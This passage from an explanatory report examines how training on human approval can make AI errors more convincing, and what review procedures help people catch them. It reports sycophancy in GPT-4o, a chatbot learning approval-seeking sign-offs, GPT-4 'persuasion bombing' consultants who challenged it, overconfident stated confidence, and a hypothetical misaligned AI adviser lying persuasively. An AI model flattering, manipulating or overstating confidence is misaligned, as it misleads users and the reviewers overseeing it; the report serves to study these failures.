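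The rerun also left 28% of answers wrong after the fix, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers were. The fix would probably still reduce the number of wrong answers that get past human reviewers. Suppose people accepted the remaining errors as often as they did after RLHF in Wen and colleagues' general-reward setting, and the earlier errors as often as before it. For every 100 answers, about 20 wrong ones would then get past them, compared with 24 before training, because there would be far fewer errors to catch.

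### Flattery learned from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for feedback can make models more likely to mislead people, and say that this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users. Unlike paid raters, users usually have no instructions to check an answer, and they give positive feedback when they like it.

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting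 sycophancy. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's own pre-launch review failed to stop the sycophantic update. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch based on the users' reactions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI had used user approval both to shape the model and to evaluate it, so the evaluation was likely to repeat the mistakes made in training.

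Several things changed at once in that update, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the ratings. An experiment at Meta isolates it better. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart. They then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much this prediction counted in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

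| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts from real users |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts in the live test. As the weight on hearts increased, the chatbot's tone became more positive and "bubbly", and its helpfulness score fell further. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both heart-trained versions. The reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores because users seldom send hearts to a chatbot that has just refused a request. Users often send a heart as they end a conversation, and with too much weight on hearts, the chatbot learned to add lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

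Only about one message in 1,000 gets a heart, so a 28% increase is small in absolute terms. Han and colleagues also didn't measure whether the chatbot made more factual errors. But the model did learn a habit that wins approval and adds nothing to the answer. Reviewers can easily ignore a cheerful sign-off, but would find it harder to ignore agreement with a conclusion they already favour.

### Measurements of convincing but unreliable output

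*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks more directly at truthfulness. Its title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard to whether they are true. It introduces an index of a model's indifference to truth and a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. RLHF made models' bullshit significantly worse. Prompting the models to reason step by step also produced more empty rhetoric and more paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. Paltering is hard for a reviewer to catch because each sentence can pass a fact-check while the overall impression is false. The index measures the model's output, not how many reviewers would believe it.

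*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with nearly 77,000 participants and 19 models. The training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive, largely by getting them to supply more information, also made their claims less accurate. The researchers set out to make some of the models persuasive, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect.

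### Persuasion bombing

A reviewer who is unsure about an answer may ask the model to justify it. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and Warwick studied what happened when management consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, reports that the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's advice, or about 60 each. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, so the 72 are probably the ones who questioned the output.

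The researchers call the escalation they saw "persuasion bombing". When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort but kept the same recommendation. After further questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with the user. In one reply it apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes large volumes of unrequested analysis that could overwhelm consultants and lead them to override their own judgement.

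Downes (2026), who writes about learning and technology, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the business case had a correct answer. If it didn't, some of this "persuasion" was the model defending a reasonable view. A reviewer would also want a correct model to use several of these tactics, such as showing its calculations or admitting a small error. Walsh reports that GPT-4 pushed its suggestions even when they were wrong, but doesn't say how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation as a result, or describe any comparison with a model that answered neutrally. The researchers blame training that aims to keep users engaged, which is plausible, but they can't establish this by observing a finished model.

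Models also often make the opposite mistake, giving up a right answer when challenged. In tests described in *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models switched to a user's answer 56.1% of the time when the user gave a full rebuttal. Rebuttals with more reasoning succeeded more often, although this may be only because they were longer. A reviewer who questions a model therefore can't tell from its reply whether it is defending a wrong answer or abandoning a right one. The researchers who studied the consultants recommend checking facts outside the chat, which for the consultants would have meant going back to the clothing company's figures.

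## Should scrutiny rise when output looks most convincing?

Reviewers who know that training can make errors more convincing may conclude that the most convincing output deserves the most suspicion. This reasoning mixes up three claims:

- A convincing look is weaker evidence that an output is correct than it feels.
- Most of the errors that remain may be in outputs that look convincing.
- Convincing outputs are wrong more often than other outputs.

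Polish is a warning sign only if convincing outputs are wrong more often, and that doesn't follow from the other two claims.

### Two piles of output

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer sorts them by first impression into convincing and unconvincing piles. Of the 800 correct outputs, 90% look convincing. The error rate in each pile then depends on how many of the 200 wrong outputs also look convincing.

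| | 30% of wrong outputs look convincing | 80% of wrong outputs look convincing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convincing pile | 780 outputs, 60 wrong (7.7%) | 880 outputs, 160 wrong (18.2%) |
| Unconvincing pile | 220 outputs, 140 wrong (63.6%) | 120 outputs, 40 wrong (33.3%) |
| Share of all errors that are in the convincing pile | 30% | 80% |

Training on human approval could raise the figure from 30% to 80%, as Wen and colleagues' experiments suggest. Selection could have a similar effect, for example if someone generates several drafts and forwards the one that reads best.

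If 30% of faulty outputs look convincing, a convincing look cuts the chance of an error from 20% to 7.7%. If 80% do, it cuts the chance only to 18.2%. A reviewer used to the earlier system would then assume that convincing outputs had less than half their actual error rate, even though they would contain most of the errors. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the real trouble with current chatbots as false answers that sound convincing, because obvious inventions are easy to catch.

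But even when 80% of wrong outputs look convincing, a convincing output is more likely to be right than an unconvincing one. Looking convincing multiplies the odds that an output is right by the share of right outputs that look convincing, divided by the share of wrong outputs that do. This ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3 in the first case and 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 in the second. A convincing look is evidence of error only if the ratio is below 1, which here means that more than 90% of wrong outputs look convincing. Something would have to make errors look more convincing than correct work, such as a model that writes more persuasively when it is wrong.

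### How well confidence tracks accuracy

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) sorts a model's answers by whether they contained a hedge. Most errors were unhedged, since about 75% of wrong answers had no hedge, as did 89% of right ones. Unhedged answers were still less likely to be wrong than hedged ones (40.2% against 64.0%), but the absence of a hedge is not much help to a reader. The figures imply that about 44% of all answers were wrong, so seeing no hedge should lower a reader's estimate of the chance of error by only about four points.

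Some of the questions left out a detail the model needed to answer them. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers to these questions mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. The others read as if the question had been complete, and 52% of the attempts were wrong.

Asking a model for a confidence score can give a better signal, depending on the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each, and had them state their confidence out of 100. The counts below are for two of the models when they had to find the evidence among irrelevant files.

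| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with confidence of 90 or more | 81, of which 9 wrong (11%) | 118, of which 22 wrong (19%) |
| Answers with lower confidence | 37, of which 14 wrong (38%) | 5, of which 4 wrong (80%) |
| Share of errors stated with confidence of 90 or more | 39% | 85% |

A reviewer could use Fable 5's confidence to decide what to check first. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence was little use for this because it was almost always near 100. Across all six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong came with a confidence of at least 80. Some of the answers graded wrong were probably correct, since the automatic grader rejected answers in an unexpected format. Under a provisional rescoring, the 72% fell to about 50%.

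Other tests also suggest that confident answers are usually more reliable, but less reliable than the stated confidence implies. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, which had an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. Accuracy rose with confidence, but the models were most overconfident on hard questions. On the hardest version of one task, guessing someone's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance of success was 9.6%.

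ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found large differences between models. Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly more confident when it was right. But five of the 15 models had worse confidence scores than someone would get by guessing at random on every four-option question and always stating 25% confidence.

Some researchers found that confidence is an even weaker sign of accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models' confidence in their answers was largely independent of whether they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a reason. In its experiments, the models contained usable information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence was nearly unrelated to that information.

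Higher confidence can even go with lower accuracy if the feature that inspires confidence is also the one that misleads. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three short exam answers and asked which author was 17, which was 28 and which was 45. The youngest had written the most formal answer. DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time, with an average confidence of 88%, while Fable 5 was right 94% of the time, with an average confidence of 67%. For five of the six models, higher confidence went with lower accuracy or was unrelated to it. Lee deliberately chose texts whose style suggested the wrong age, so the result shows that such cases exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

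### When errors look better than correct work

Scientific papers provide some evidence that polished writing can become a sign of weaker work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, papers posted before peer review. Among papers without signs of AI assistance, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to be published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among AI-assisted papers, they were less likely to be. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

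This is only a correlation, from data that end in June 2024. Kusumegi and colleagues also inferred AI use from the wording of abstracts, which is an imperfect method. Complex prose isn't necessarily convincing either, since Hazra and colleagues found that people edited abstracts less when they were easy to read.

The political persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues come closer to the worry about models that argue harder when they are wrong. An average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, 16% of them inaccurate, or about 0.9 inaccurate claims per conversation. The most persuasive setups averaged 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, or about 6.6 per conversation.

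The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of supplying more information, because telling one model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive. Reviewers therefore have some reason to be wary when a system tuned to persuade gives a long list of supporting facts.

When a model is told which side to argue, a good argument is much weaker evidence than usual that its conclusion is true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. In the first study, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The sizes of these changes did not differ significantly. People rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than the arguments against them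 (4.11 out of 5 compared with 3.84), although nearly all of the theories were false. However, very large changes in belief were more common when the chatbot argued against the theory.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested a chatbot's persuasiveness on questions about science, logic and probability. In the first experiment's final round, a chatbot told to argue against the participant's own answer persuaded them 76% of the time when it was arguing for the truth and 82% when it wasn't, a difference that was not significant. For these participants, being persuaded was almost no indication of whether the chatbot was right.

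*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which deliberately misleading explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. But most of this evidence comes from models told or tuned to persuade, and even then true and false conclusions were usually about equally convincing. For an ordinary AI-drafted report, the evidence supports giving polish little weight, but not counting it against the report.

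### What a deeper check is worth

Outputs that are less likely to be wrong can still deserve more checking. The value of a deep check, such as tracing every figure in a brief to its source, is

Reviewers can estimate the net value of an extra check by multiplying four quantities and subtracting the resources the check uses. The quantities are the probability that the output is wrong, given how it looks; the added chance that the check finds the error; the loss if the error escapes; and the probability that no later check catches it, given how the output looks.

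Suppose a deep check takes 15 minutes and makes the reviewer 60 percentage points more likely to find an error, and an error that escapes costs 500 minutes. A colleague will also read each output later. Unconvincing work puts the colleague on guard, so they miss only 5% of its errors, but they miss 90% of the errors in convincing work. With the piles from the 30% case, the values are:

| | Convincing output | Unconvincing output |
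| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that it is wrong | 7.7% | 63.6% |
| Chance that no later check catches the error | 90% | 5% |
| Expected saving from a deep check | 20.8 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Value after the 15-minute cost | +5.8 minutes | −5.5 minutes |

The convincing outputs deserve the deep check even though they are about an eighth as likely to be wrong. So scrutiny could rise with polish even if convincing work is no less accurate. In *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, Stein describes the underlying worry that errors leaving no trace don't feel wrong and so never prompt a review.

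If losses are equal and checks are equally effective, the conclusion holds only if the colleague misses errors in convincing work at least 8.3 times as often as in unconvincing work, or 1.8 times as often in the 80% case. If the reviewer is the last person to check anything, no later check will catch errors in either pile, so this argument for checking convincing work more no longer applies. The formula also treats errors that someone catches later as harmless, which is optimistic.

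How convincing a draft looks can also affect how much a deep check raises the chance of finding an error. A quick read already catches many of the faults in a visibly poor draft, so a deep check adds less. But the errors in a convincing draft may be hidden so well that a deep check misses them too.

A reviewer can also choose how long to check. Lijo models checking as a search, in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then levels off. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and letting it escape costs 600. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), or 0.85%, and the best time to spend is

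5 × ln(error rate / 0.85%) minutes.

For the two piles in the 30% case, this gives about 11 minutes for a convincing output and 22 for an unconvincing one, so an eightfold difference in the error rate justifies only twice as much checking. In the 80% case, the times are about 15 and 18 minutes. If errors in convincing work also take twice as long to find, the best time for a convincing output in the 80% case rises to about 24 minutes, more than for an unconvincing one.

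### Calibrated trust

One policy is to check an output more closely the more likely it is to be wrong, judging by every available clue, including its polish and the model's stated confidence. This makes the best use of reviewers' time if the clues are reliable.

In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested whether reviewers could use AI tools' confidence to decide which items to skip in six kinds of financial document work. The tools gave a source passage and a confidence level for each item. Ahuja used half the cases to set a confidence level above which reviewers could skip an item, then applied it to the other half. Reviewers had to check only 49% of the output, and in 17 of the 20 setups, missed errors made up no more than 1% of items. The saving is measured against checking everything, which Ahuja's method requires when there are no confidence levels, so it is smaller if reviewers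 have other ways to choose what to check.

The method works only where stated confidence helps distinguish right items from wrong ones. For summaries of real company filings, it did so barely better than a coin toss. Readers may also be tempted to accept a summary because it reads well.

Calibration also goes out of date when a new model makes more convincing errors, and trusting too much does more harm than trusting too little. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are loses up to 33.5 minutes per task, including time lost later to missed errors, while one who thinks they are ten times more common loses 7. Lijo also tested an AI reviewer on briefs with nine figures each. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

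### Suspicion that grows with persuasiveness

A second policy is to give unusually persuasive output extra checks. This makes sense if the source's output would be equally persuasive for any conclusion, or if everyone else is likely to miss a convincing error. It would also have helped the consultants whose chatbot answered each challenge with more statistics and reassurance.

Suspicion causes many false alarms if it leads a reviewer to reject work without testing it. Suppose the reviewer sends back a random one in ten of the convincing outputs. In the 30% case, this stops 6 errors and sends back 72 correct outputs, or 12 false alarms per error. In the 80% case, it stops 16 errors and sends back the same 72 correct outputs, or 4.5 false alarms per error. Either way, the false alarm rate rises by nine percentage points. Testing the suspicious outputs avoids most of these false alarms, but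 the reviewer spends most of the testing time on correct work.

Good evidence also makes an output more convincing. If reviewers are more suspicious of output with clear reasoning and checkable sources, the people who configure AI systems have a reason to leave them out, and leaving them out would make errors harder to find.

The policy may also fail against the errors it is meant to catch. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician whose usually excellent AI adviser falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI makes this claim in the same helpful tone as its accurate advice, so watching for unusually persuasive claims would not help the politician catch it. The scenario isn't evidence, but it shows why suspicion based on style would work only if lies had a distinctive style. According to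 the essay, people who distrust very capable AI will also work more slowly and may lose out to those who trust it.

### Scrutiny fixed before anyone sees the output

The third policy is to decide how much checking a task needs before the output exists, based on the harm an error could do. The reviewer then can't skip a check because the draft is persuasive. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI-produced research, in which a person writes down the claims and the conditions for accepting them before the automated checks begin. Stating the stakes may itself improve reviewing. Jarmak describes studies in which people engaged more with checking when the consequences of an error were more salient, or when checking took less effort.

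A rule that ignores how convincing an output looks discards useful information. Suppose an organisation has time for 220 deep checks in the 30% case. If it chooses outputs of equal stakes at random, about 44 of them will be wrong. If it checks the unconvincing pile, 140 will be. In the 80% case, 120 checks reach 24 wrong outputs at random and 40 in the unconvincing pile, so ignoring appearance matters less when appearance is a weaker guide to errors. Stakes can also be hard to judge in advance, since a routine reply to a customer may turn out to promise a refund.

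A sensible compromise is to set a minimum amount of checking based on the stakes, add more when faults are visible, and never reduce it because the output is polished. With Lijo's figures, reviewers following a 15-minute minimum would spend about four minutes too long on each convincing output in the 30% case and about the right time in the 80% case. That small amount of extra time is worthwhile because reviewers don't have to know which case applies. Organisations can build such minimums into risk tiers and random samples.

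Reviewers, then, do best to be extra suspicious of persuasive output only when they have a specific reason, such as when someone gave the model a conclusion to defend or picked the most persuasive of twenty drafts.

### Persuasive advice on questions without a test

All three policies depend on a careful reviewer being able to find the error. But on some questions, such as how much weight a government should give to the interests of future generations, there is no agreed test of whether an answer is right. An AI system could give persuasive but mistaken advice on such a question, even if nobody intended to deceive, and people might act on it for decades.

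Training could make convincing but mistaken output more likely. If a developer rewards a model when professional philosophers rate its moral arguments highly, the model learns to write arguments that philosophers find convincing. As with any raters, their approval favours correct conclusions only if they can tell correct conclusions from mistaken ones, and moral questions have no answer key for checking whether they can.

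People also struggle to learn whom to trust when they never see the correct answers. Across their experiments, Jones and colleagues compared assistants that were always right with assistants that were always wrong. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the reliable assistants persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable ones 21%. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. The questions did have correct answers, but participants who never saw them were in much the same position as someone taking advice on ethics.

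Instructing the model to be truthful may help less on disputed moral questions than on factual ones. When Costello and colleagues told their chatbot to use only accurate information, its arguments for conspiracy theories raised belief by 4.6 points instead of 11.9, while its arguments against them remained about as effective. This worked because the model could often tell which factual claims were true. On a disputed moral question, the model may not know which answer is right, and an argument can mislead without containing any factual errors. A developer could instead penalise a model whenever it wins approval for a wrong answer to a question whose answer can be checked, but it is uncertain whether this would improve its behaviour on questions whose answers can't be.

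Reading such advice more closely may help little, because it only slightly raises the chance of finding the error. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can trust AI-written work, verify it or ignore it, and shows that when verification takes too much effort, only trusting and ignoring remain. Readers who ignore all the advice may miss some that is better than what they would have thought of themselves.

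Reviewers who can't find a flaw in a persuasive output may still be able to limit the harm if it turns out to be wrong. For example, an official who finds an AI system's case for a constitutional change compelling could recommend an ordinary law instead, which a later parliament could repeal.

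## Which review procedures keep judgement independent?

Reviewers who see an AI's answer first tend to start from it, as the Greek teachers did with the suggested grade. An organisation can try to prevent this by changing the order of the steps, the work each verdict takes, the reviewers' pay or training, or the number of reviewers. Researchers have tested most of these changes. A few seem to help people tell right output from wrong. Others mainly change how ready people are to reject output, so reviewers miss fewer errors but reject more correct work, or the reverse.

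### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes reviewers think for themselves before they can accept an AI suggestion. Doctors used such steps before AI, for example a checklist or a pause before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea on AI advice before chatbots became common. They showed 199 online workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but it misidentified the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

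The researchers tried three kinds of forcing:

- *On demand*: people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- *Update*: people decided first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- *Wait*: people saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Other participants either saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI. The figures below give the share of meals for which people chose the right ingredient to remove.

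| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with forcing. Despite this improvement, people without AI still did far better on those meals. On the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

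Forcing didn't change overall performance, apparently because people benefited less from good advice. The figures imply that on meals the AI got right, the share of correct choices fell from about 72% to 67%. There were three times as many of these meals as meals it got wrong, so a small loss on the first group cancelled most of a large gain on the second. The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether deciding first works better than a 30-second wait.

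People found the forcing designs more complex. They also trusted these designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, although neither difference was significant. Higher trust in a system and a stronger wish to use it were both associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong, which is another reason not to choose review software by user ratings.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people's accuracy on the full decision rose from 2% to 11%. The others' accuracy rose from 3% to 6%, a gain that could be due to chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove, so the evidence for unequal benefits is mixed.

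Forcing is harder to design for a long document, because the reviewer can't guess the answer first. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied it to the plan that an AI system shows before carrying out a writing task, such as summarising a news article. Each of the 214 participants reviewed five plans and the resulting drafts. Three plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

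The group that looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and the group that considered a failed step accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance. Neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed", so the result doesn't show that looking for assumptions is better than having no forcing step. Participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful.

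A second analysis by Ghosh and colleagues, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, reversed the order of the groups. The group that looked for assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of giving accurate feedback. The analysis also made the tasks with planted errors appear easier than the error-free ones, although the raw figures show the opposite. Swapped codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback would explain both reversals, but the paper mentions no such mistake. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is weak evidence for or against this kind of forcing.

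### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Someone who decides first and then sees the AI's answer still has to choose between the two, and people are often bad at this. The hybrid confirmation tree, which *Beyond AI advice* compares with the usual practice of showing people AI advice, removes that choice:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
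2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

The comparison covered ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting whether an offender would be arrested again. The researchers simulated the procedure by combining answers that people in earlier studies had given without AI help. In all ten datasets, the simulated procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. It required a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

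The gain came from making better use of correct AI answers. The table covers cases where the first person and the AI disagreed.

| | AI advice shown | Hybrid confirmation tree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI right: final decision follows it | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final decision rejects it | 80% | 47% |

The tree was worse at catching AI errors than showing people the advice, because it overturns the AI's answer only if two people independently disagree with it. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, and the AI's mistakes are no harder for people than other cases. One person working alone would reject 70% of the AI's wrong answers, but two people would both reject only 49%.

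The same arithmetic shows why the tree can still be more accurate overall. If h is the accuracy of each person and a that of the AI, and their mistakes are independent, the tree is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a.

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, both people are right and the AI is wrong, and only the AI and the second person are right. With h at 70% and a at 80%, the total is 82.6%, slightly better than the AI alone and much better than either person alone.

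Compared with showing the advice, the tree was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, so the tree would produce roughly 80 fewer false alarms and 27 more escaped errors per 1,000 cases. That is worthwhile only if an escaped error does less than about three times the harm of a false alarm, which is doubtful for a missed cancer. An organisation could keep the independent judgements but treat a disagreement as a reason to examine the evidence more closely instead of putting it to a vote, though the ten datasets can't show how well that would work.

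The second person handles only the disputed cases, so a scarce expert can take that role. The least accurate third of participants did about 17 points better in the tree than with AI advice when one of the most accurate people broke their ties. When one of the least accurate people broke the ties, participants of every skill level did slightly worse in the tree than with AI advice.

The procedure also requires the first person to do the task without AI. That is manageable when the task is classifying one image, but for a 20-page report it would mean writing the report. A reviewer could instead note the main figures from the sources before opening the draft, which would at least give them something of their own to compare it with.

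It is probably best to keep those notes out of the chat, because the AI's agreement adds little if it has already seen the reviewer's answer. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) found that users' mistakes spread into the AI's responses and made both its feedback and the users' final work worse. Training users in AI literacy and prompt writing made the AI less likely to repeat their wrong answers but didn't stop the problem.

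### The effort of rejecting, and the reward

A review form can make rejecting work more tedious than approving it. To test how much this matters, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each worker saw ten tables and marked each figure as correct or incorrect. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors.

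The experiment randomly varied three conditions. Some workers had to type the right value whenever they rejected a figure, while others could just mark it as wrong. For each worker, the first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of base pay of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

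Workers who had to type in the right value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The extra work seems to have made people want more evidence before rejecting a figure, without making them noticeably worse at judging it. Where missed errors are the main concern, it makes sense to let reviewers flag a problem with one click and leave the correction for later.

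The three early errors had no clear effect on how people treated the next seven figures, perhaps because many workers hadn't recognised them as errors. The bonus made no clear difference either. It was small and only one in ten workers would receive it, so a better reward might have more effect.

Other experiments with pay have had mixed results. Pay made no significant difference to Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists, but pay combined with feedback helped the puzzle solvers in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a chatbot that was usually wrong on the questions asked. Paying people who had the chatbot raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, but people without it scored 27%.

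Money can't make up for missing knowledge. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the type of error made far more difference than any feature of the procedure. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules on what counts as a company's emissions, even though those rules appeared on every screen. Only 21% of workers correctly judged one accurate figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the difference between two accounting methods.

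Workers didn't slow down for errors, either. They spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones, so a manager could not have told from review time alone which reviews had failed.

### Choosing the reviewer

About 1,200 of the workers had completed a seemingly unrelated survey on their attitudes to AI a week before the task. Those who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate. They caught more errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. The link remained after Beck and colleagues accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, and attitudes predicted performance better than any demographic factor.

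This finding doesn't justify hiring only sceptics. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so being ready to reject figures helped more than it would at a checkpoint where one in fifty is wrong. Attitudes also weren't randomly assigned, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways that matter, such as how carefully they read.

Knowledge of the subject also seems to protect people slightly from wrong AI suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI suggested a wrong label, the tutors gave a wrong answer 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups didn't differ significantly on the same questions, so the tutors' advantage seems to come more from resisting bad suggestions than from being better at the task.

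### Warnings and training

The easiest intervention is to warn reviewers that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first, telling people that the AI was wrong 20% of the time did more to stop them following its mistakes than telling them it was right 80% of the time.

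In the third experiment, a general warning about AI errors helped somewhat, but people who saw the AI's suggestions still made more mistakes than those who classified the samples on their own. On this task, hiding the suggestions worked better than warning people about them.

A stronger instruction may not work any better. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, told some participants to stay sceptical and question every piece of AI advice on two image classification tasks. According to TRR 318, the research programme behind the study, the instruction had hardly any effect on how people used the advice and tended to worsen their performance. Participants lost trust as the advice got worse, with or without the instruction, and didn't fully regain it when the advice improved.

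A short lesson on AI can make people more suspicious of its answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave Estonian students in their last year of school a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, while a control group got only a brief general introduction. Both groups then attempted eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong.

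| | Introduction only | AI literacy text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 56% | 49% |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 19% | 37% |

Only the increase in rejected correct suggestions was statistically significant. Sensitivity calculated from the group averages fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, so the students who read the text were, if anything, worse at telling good suggestions from bad ones. All of these figures are very uncertain because the study had only 36 students. Students who took longer to decide also accepted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more correct ones.

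Practice may work better than reading. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 took a two-hour workshop in which they tried prompts, evaluated the answers and revised the prompts where necessary. Two days later, they solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

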